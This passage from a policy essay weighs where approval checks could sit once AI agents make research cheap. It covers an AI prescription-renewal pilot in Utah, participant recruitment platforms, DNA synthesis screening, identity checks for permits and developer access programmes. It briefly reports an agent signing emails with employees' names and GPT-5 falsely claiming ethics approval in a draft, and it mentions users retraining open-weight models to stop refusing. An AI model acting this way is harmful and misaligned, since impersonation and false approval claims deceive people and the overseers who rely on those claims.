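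The acne pilot is very new, so the available results come from an older one. Since January, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that the company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a check of 10 percent of cases in the second phase.)

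In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed the other 9 percent and backed about a third of the first doctor's objections, so both doctors objected to 3 percent of the recommended renewals and at least one agreed with the AI on 97 percent. Doctronic has publicly given 97 percent as its rate of agreement with doctors, but that measure is lenient because it counts a renewal as correct if either doctor accepts it.

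Some disagreement is normal. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. However, the physicians were judging information the AI had gathered. According to Nonalgorithmic, an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the system can see patients' laboratory results or their doctors' notes. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be safe. If a patient has a worrying test result that neither the AI nor the reviewer has seen, both will make the same wrong decision.

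Later figures are less impressive. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the AI on each. Doctronic reports that no patient has been harmed, but with so few completed renewals, even a perfect record could not rule out a serious harm rate of one in 200.

The early reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which earns money when renewals go through. The state has since started an independent review by ten volunteer clinicians. Doctors thought 31 percent of the AI's referrals to them were overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. The tuned system would no longer be the one the doctors had tested, so a staged approval should go back to fuller checks after any change that could affect who gets a medicine.

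In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, asked the state to suspend it. The state refused, partly because doctors were still checking every request, but the board was worried about what would happen when they stopped. The American College of Physicians points out in a letter that a refill request can let a doctor notice that a patient is getting worse. A patient who renews online for $4 may not see a doctor, and counting correct renewals won't show what the doctor would have found.

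Utah has been stricter with Nolla than with Doctronic about liability for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and send disputes to private arbitration. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm in this way. It also restricts the company to the services in its written proposal unless all parties agree in writing to a change. Being able to sue the company matters more to patients when there are fewer checks before each prescription.

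Starting with full checks need not take much of doctors' time. Utah has about 40 new pilot proposals, according to its slides. If the state accepted all of them and doctors spent ten minutes on each of the first 100 patients in every pilot, the checks would take about 670 hours. Deciding which proposals are safe enough to try on anyone would be harder.

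## Placing review where an AI agent still needs someone's cooperation

Cheaper review attracts only people who have some reason to apply. In the earlier example, the owner of the supplement shop would lose only $500 worth of help by going without approval, so a $2,000 review wasn't worth it. One remedy is to lower the price of review, and another is to make skipping it expensive again. If every company that supplies paid participants required approval, and finding 100 strangers some other way cost the owner an extra $1,800, skipping review would cost $2,300 and the owner would apply.

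Placing review at these points works only for things an agent can't produce by itself. An agent can write a protocol, a consent form, the software for an experiment and a convincing letter from an ethics board, but it needs other people to supply DNA, a sterile laboratory, a hundred volunteers, money or a legal identity. Most users also depend on the company that runs the model. Anyone who provides one of these can ask for proof of approval first.

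The people who ask for proof don't have to judge the project themselves. Recruitment companies could leave that to an ethics board, as hospitals and funders do. But the check fails if the proof is easy to fake, or if the applicant can get the same help from someone who doesn't ask.

### Recruitment platforms

Prolific supplied the participants for Stanford's Auto-Psych and for Explore Science's agents. Prolific's *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?* tells researchers to get ethics approval first if their institution or company requires it. The supplement shop doesn't require it, so its owner doesn't need approval under this rule. According to Prolific's *Account approval and verification*, people who sign up with a private email address must explain what kinds of studies they want to run and why. Ethics approval is not on the list of things Prolific asks them to send.

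Prolific also requires researchers to warn participants about upsetting material and debrief them afterwards. They may run studies involving deception only with people who have said they would accept being misled. Staff can pause a study that lacks a warning and put the researcher's account on hold. These rules make studies safer, but staff can act only if somebody notices a problem. When a study runs on outside software, Prolific sees its name, description, filters and link, but not the participants' answers. The company also tells researchers to give participants a contact outside the research team, but someone working alone with an agent may have nobody to name.

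Some recruitment services already require approval. ResearchMatch is a volunteer registry funded by the National Institutes of Health. The Irving Institute's *ResearchMatch*, a guide for researchers at Columbia University, says that researchers must submit evidence that an IRB has approved or exempted their study before they can contact volunteers. A liaison at the researcher's own institution then reviews the request. For online studies on students, Florida Tech's *Setting up an Online Study* requires a five-digit approval code and an expiry date, and the study becomes inactive when the approval expires. Sona Systems, which makes the software, advertises this enforcement as a feature.

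An approval number is weak proof by itself. Prystawski and colleagues print their Stanford approval number in their paper, as good practice requires, so anyone could copy it into a form. An applicant could also invent a board, as GAO did in 2009 using a mailbox. A recruitment platform would need to look the number up in a record kept by a board it had reason to trust. The record should give the researcher's name, the expiry date, the maximum number of participants and the approved consent form, so that staff could compare that form with the one participants will see.

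The shop owner could still avoid the check by running the test on the shop's own website instead of a platform, showing the frightening messages to half the visitors and comparing sales. The University of Zurich's researchers found their subjects on a public forum. A rule for platforms would therefore protect people who knowingly agreed to be in a study, but miss many who don't know they are in one.

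It could also shut out people who don't need an ethics board. Prolific lists start-ups, pollsters, AI developers and independent researchers among its users. Many of them ask harmless questions, such as whether people can find the checkout button on a website. At Explore Science's prices, an experiment with 100 people costs about $1,700, so a $2,000 review would more than double the cost.

The platform could instead require approval only for studies that involve deception or need a content warning, since researchers already have to declare both. Some researchers would then stop declaring them, so staff would have to check a random sample of the studies with neither declaration.

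People could also be falsely reassured if they mistook a platform's acceptance of a study for ethics review. Ohio University's *Using Third Party/Crowdsourcing Platforms for Participant Recruitment and Study Distribution* warns researchers that such acceptance does not replace the university's own review.

### Suppliers of biological materials

Laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to the customer's specification. An agent can help design an experiment with a dangerous organism, but someone still has to obtain the material. This makes suppliers a good place for a check. American policy on these suppliers changed in late 2026.

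CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the new policy the White House issued on November 5 for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets standards for the screeners that check orders and tests whether the screeners meet them. The Department of Health and Human Services publishes a list of suppliers that follow the rules. People and institutions with federal life sciences funding must buy only from listed suppliers. The suppliers must verify who their customers are, send every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) to an approved screener, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The 2024 framework that this policy replaces relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances.

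The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a machine must refuse any job that an approved screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Without this rule, a laboratory could stop depending on suppliers by buying one machine. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to watch what their staff buy.

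The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Its main gap, which resembles the Common Rule's, is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that sell only to them have little reason to pay for screening. A Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would close the gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that the bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen all their orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in 2027. Major American suppliers support a law that covers the whole market, because competitors can now undercut them by skipping the checks.

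Buyers can also get around American screening rules by ordering from foreign suppliers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Suppliers elsewhere may also adopt screening to sell to American customers. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own interest. For example, large suppliers might favour requirements that small competitors can't afford.

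Screening is useful only if enough suppliers do it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) propose that more than 80 percent of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want it to be hard for a dangerous customer to find out which suppliers don't screen.

Suppose exactly 80 percent of suppliers screen orders, and their screening catches every dangerous one. A customer who knows which suppliers don't screen can always get a dangerous order filled. One who has to choose at random has a 20 percent chance with the first supplier. If a refusal has no consequences and the customer tries five suppliers, the chance rises to 67 percent. If the first refusal leads to a report and an investigation that stops the customer, the chance stays at 20 percent. Reporting flagged orders may therefore matter as much as persuading the last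 few suppliers to screen.

Supplier screening differs from ethics review because the supplier examines the customer and the order, not the experiment. A supplier could ask for a safety committee's approval when an order raises concern. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved in July, covers the research itself.

Customer checks could exclude community laboratories and people without an institution. One of the targets Monrad and colleagues set is cheap, easy access for legitimate customers. A supplier could provide this by accepting a verified identity for ordinary orders and requiring an institutional affiliation only for sensitive ones. Someone like Paul Conyngham, who had a cancer vaccine made for his dog, could also work through university laboratories, which would then be responsible for the order.

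### Laboratories, money and publication

A university can refuse laboratory space, computer accounts or money to researchers who have no approval. *AI Agents*, the University of Kansas's June 2026 guidance, says that research on people still needs IRB review when agents do the work. It also tells staff not to let agents control active sessions in the university's clinical, finance or research systems. Such rules help keep existing review in place, but they apply only to people who belong to the university.

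Payment has become a better point for review because agents have made everything else so cheap. In Explore Science's project, payments to participants were about 93 percent of the reported cost. Linguistics researchers at Northwestern University who want their department to pay for a Prolific study must send a copy of the IRB's approval letter with their request, according to the university's *Requesting Funds for Prolific*. The department pays amounts above $500 in two parts, so it could also withhold the second part if early participants reported a problem.

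The shop owner pays out of the shop's takings and has no funder to satisfy. Journals have even less influence, since the owner doesn't want to publish and a journal checks only after the participants have taken part. Funders and journals shut out few people unfairly, provided they accept a good explanation of why a study needed no review, but they have no influence over people who want neither grants nor articles.

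### Verified identity for permits

The agent that ran the Stockholm café could apply to the police because their website didn't require Sweden's electronic identity. In other cases, it reportedly signed emails with employees' names. A permit office could require a named person to log in with a verified identity and electronically sign a statement confirming the important facts, such as that they had measured the pavement.

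This would restore the record of who is responsible, though a signed sketch can still be wrong. It would also let offices that receive too many applications limit how many each person may have open at once. Without verified identities, an agent could get around the limit by applying under new names.

A careless owner could give the agent their login or sign without reading. A penalty for false statements would discourage this, but an office would have to inspect some of the sites to catch violations. Recent immigrants and others without the usual electronic identity are most at risk of unfair exclusion, but they could show a passport at a counter instead. Where a country already has an electronic identity system, the extra cost should be small.

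### AI developers as gatekeepers

Developers could train their models to ask about approval before helping. A model that always asked would be more reliable than human helpers, who ask only sometimes, and asking would take almost no effort. Some users have never heard of ethics review, and the question might lead them to find a review board or drop the most frightening messages.

A model could also refuse to write that an ethics board has approved a study unless the user supplies details of the approval. That would have prevented the false claim in GPT-5's draft survey for AI Village. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models are meant to weigh harms against benefits, so they have to judge when to bring up ethics approval.

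Users can lie, though, as the Zurich researchers did when they told their model that the forum's users had consented. A model can't tell a real approval letter from one that another agent wrote, so it would need access to the same board records as a recruitment platform. It would do better to ask about approval whenever a task involves studying people, and to insist on proof only when the plan includes deception, drugs or vulnerable participants. It shouldn't refuse to help with every unapproved survey, since most contain no questions that could hurt anyone.

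Developers can also restrict their most capable models to approved customers. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, only to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* says the applicant must be an organisation doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit. The organisation must have a way for staff to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety. Only people with an approved need may use the model, and the person who applies must pass a government ID check.

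A separate programme gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's main models for biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires that the research fit the organisation's mission and have its authorisation. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover third-party claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms, which gives it a financial reason to supervise its staff.

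These programmes check the institution more than the individual project. The person who signs the biology form declares that they have "obtained all internal approvals required to pursue the Program". That covers joining the programme, so an organisation could honestly sign it before anyone had reviewed a particular experiment. OpenAI can ask for more documents, but the declaration is only a promise. The programmes provide certification, a record of who is responsible and the power to withdraw access, but they don't give a say to people outside the laboratory who might be exposed to the organism. They also cover biology, so the owner of the supplement shop would never come across them.

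### Power, open-weight models and outsiders

If a few developers decide who may use the best models, they gain power over which research happens. OpenAI can suspend a customer in the biology programme at its sole discretion and without a refund. An American ethics board must give written reasons and a chance to respond, but the suspension clause doesn't guarantee customers either. A developer also earns money from the customers it admits, which is the conflict of interest Partnoy saw in auditors.

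OpenAI argues in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that advanced AI should give defenders against biological threats an advantage, and that vetted partners should therefore have access to it. This is a good reason to give some people access first, but it doesn't show that a company should choose them. An independent board could judge the project, and the developer would only confirm the board's decision. Applicants would also need somewhere to appeal.

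Access programmes don't work for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run it. The developer can't require users to get approval or withdraw access later, and users can train the model to stop refusing. They can also use a restricted model for most of a project and an open one for the step the restricted model refused. If open-weight models lag some months behind the best closed ones, restricting the closed ones mainly delays misuse. Checks on materials don't have this weakness, because a DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever model helped to write it.

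Requiring an institutional affiliation also shuts out capable people who don't have one. Conyngham would probably not have qualified for OpenAI's biology programmes, although the university specialists who examined his plan agreed to help. Even researchers inside institutions have trouble. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers selected institutions a less restricted service, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some people doing useful work.

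Whether exclusion is worth it depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose an access rule shuts out 10,000 harmless users, each of whom would have gained $100 from the model. The rule costs them $1 million in total, so it would break even if it lowered the probability of an organism release that does $10 billion in harm by 1 in 10,000. A similar rule for questionnaires would almost certainly cost more than it saved. Developers could exclude fewer people by accepting independent researchers whose projects a university or commercial board has reviewed.

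### Liability, insurance, registration and incident reports

Other measures can replace some functions of an approval step without requiring anyone's consent. Liability can do this when victims can find the person responsible and that person can pay. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to trace an organism to its source as a deterrent.

The threat of liability can also create new approval steps. In 2022 the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse advised researchers to get written approval from their department before using Prolific, because the department might have to pay if someone made a claim. Concerned departments could ask about extra insurance. The form for academic staff warned that a researcher might be sued personally. A department asked for such approval may think only about its budget, but it has a reason to ask what the researcher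 is planning.

Compulsory insurance covers harm that the people who cause it couldn't pay for. Suppose an experiment has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm, and victims would sue in one in ten cases of harm. Someone with $50,000 would pay $50 on average (0.01 × 0.1 × $50,000). An insurer that covers the full harm would pay $1,000 on average, and would charge at least that much. The higher price would deter some experiments, and the insurer might offer a discount for safer designs or for a board's approval. Insurance could therefore replace some of the deterrence, improvement and certification that approval steps provide.

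The premium still falls far short of the $10,000 of expected harm, because most victims never sue. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk of a harm that has never occurred, and might refuse to cover a harmless but unusual project. Somebody also has to check that people are insured, because someone who can skip ethics review can skip insurance too, unless a platform, supplier or landlord asks to see the policy.

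Registration replaces the record that an application creates. The person running a study would enter their verified name, what they plan to do and whom it might affect, which should take less than an hour. Prystawski and colleagues publicly registered their large follow-up experiment in advance, but scientists usually do this to prove that they didn't change their hypotheses after seeing the results. A safety register would have to list the risks as well. If people had to register a week before starting, outsiders such as a forum's moderators would also have time to object. But nobody disinterested would judge the study or be able to refuse it unless someone read the entries and had the power to act on them.

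Incident reporting makes it easier to stop an act after it has begun. It can also improve later studies, because other people learn what went wrong. The new DNA policy and OpenAI's biology terms both require reports. A recruitment platform could also let participants report harm directly. That would be more reliable than waiting for the researcher to admit it, but it only works if participants know about the experiment.

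### Comparing the options

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each check works, since nobody has compared the options in a trial.

| Option | Harm covered | Ease of avoidance | Cost | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment platforms ask for approval | Distress, deception and loss of privacy in paid studies | Easy: recruit elsewhere | Low for platforms, high for researchers who need a review | Start-ups and independent researchers |
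| DNA suppliers screen orders and customers | Release of dangerous organisms | Hard if nearly all suppliers screen, easier for private buyers now | Moderate | Community laboratories |
| Permit offices verify identity | False or careless applications | Fairly easy: sign without reading | Low | People without a recognised identity |
| Funders and journals ask for approval | Harm in academic research | Easy for people who want neither money nor publication | Low, mostly in place | Few people |
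| AI models ask about approval | Any harm an agent might assist | Easy: lie or use an open-weight model | Very low | Few people, if models insist only on risky projects |
| AI developers restrict access | Misuse of expert biological help | Hard for the best closed models, easy if an open-weight model is good enough | High for applicants | People without an institution |
| Compulsory insurance | Harm that victims can trace and sue over | Easy unless someone checks the policy | Moderate to high | People whom insurers won't cover |
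| Registration and incident reporting | Mostly repeated harm | Easy unless someone checks the register | Low | Almost nobody |

The case for supplier screening is the strongest because it covers the worst harm, it works whichever AI model the customer uses, and most customers only have to prove who they are. Extending it to private buyers would do more for safety than requiring an approval number for every online survey.

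For research on people, less burdensome measures make more sense. AI agents could ask users whether their study has been approved, and recruitment platforms could require registration for every study and a review board's approval for the risky ones. These measures would reach many people who mean well but don't know that their plan is dangerous. They would do little to stop a shop owner from secretly experimenting on customers, because the owner already has participants, money and a website.
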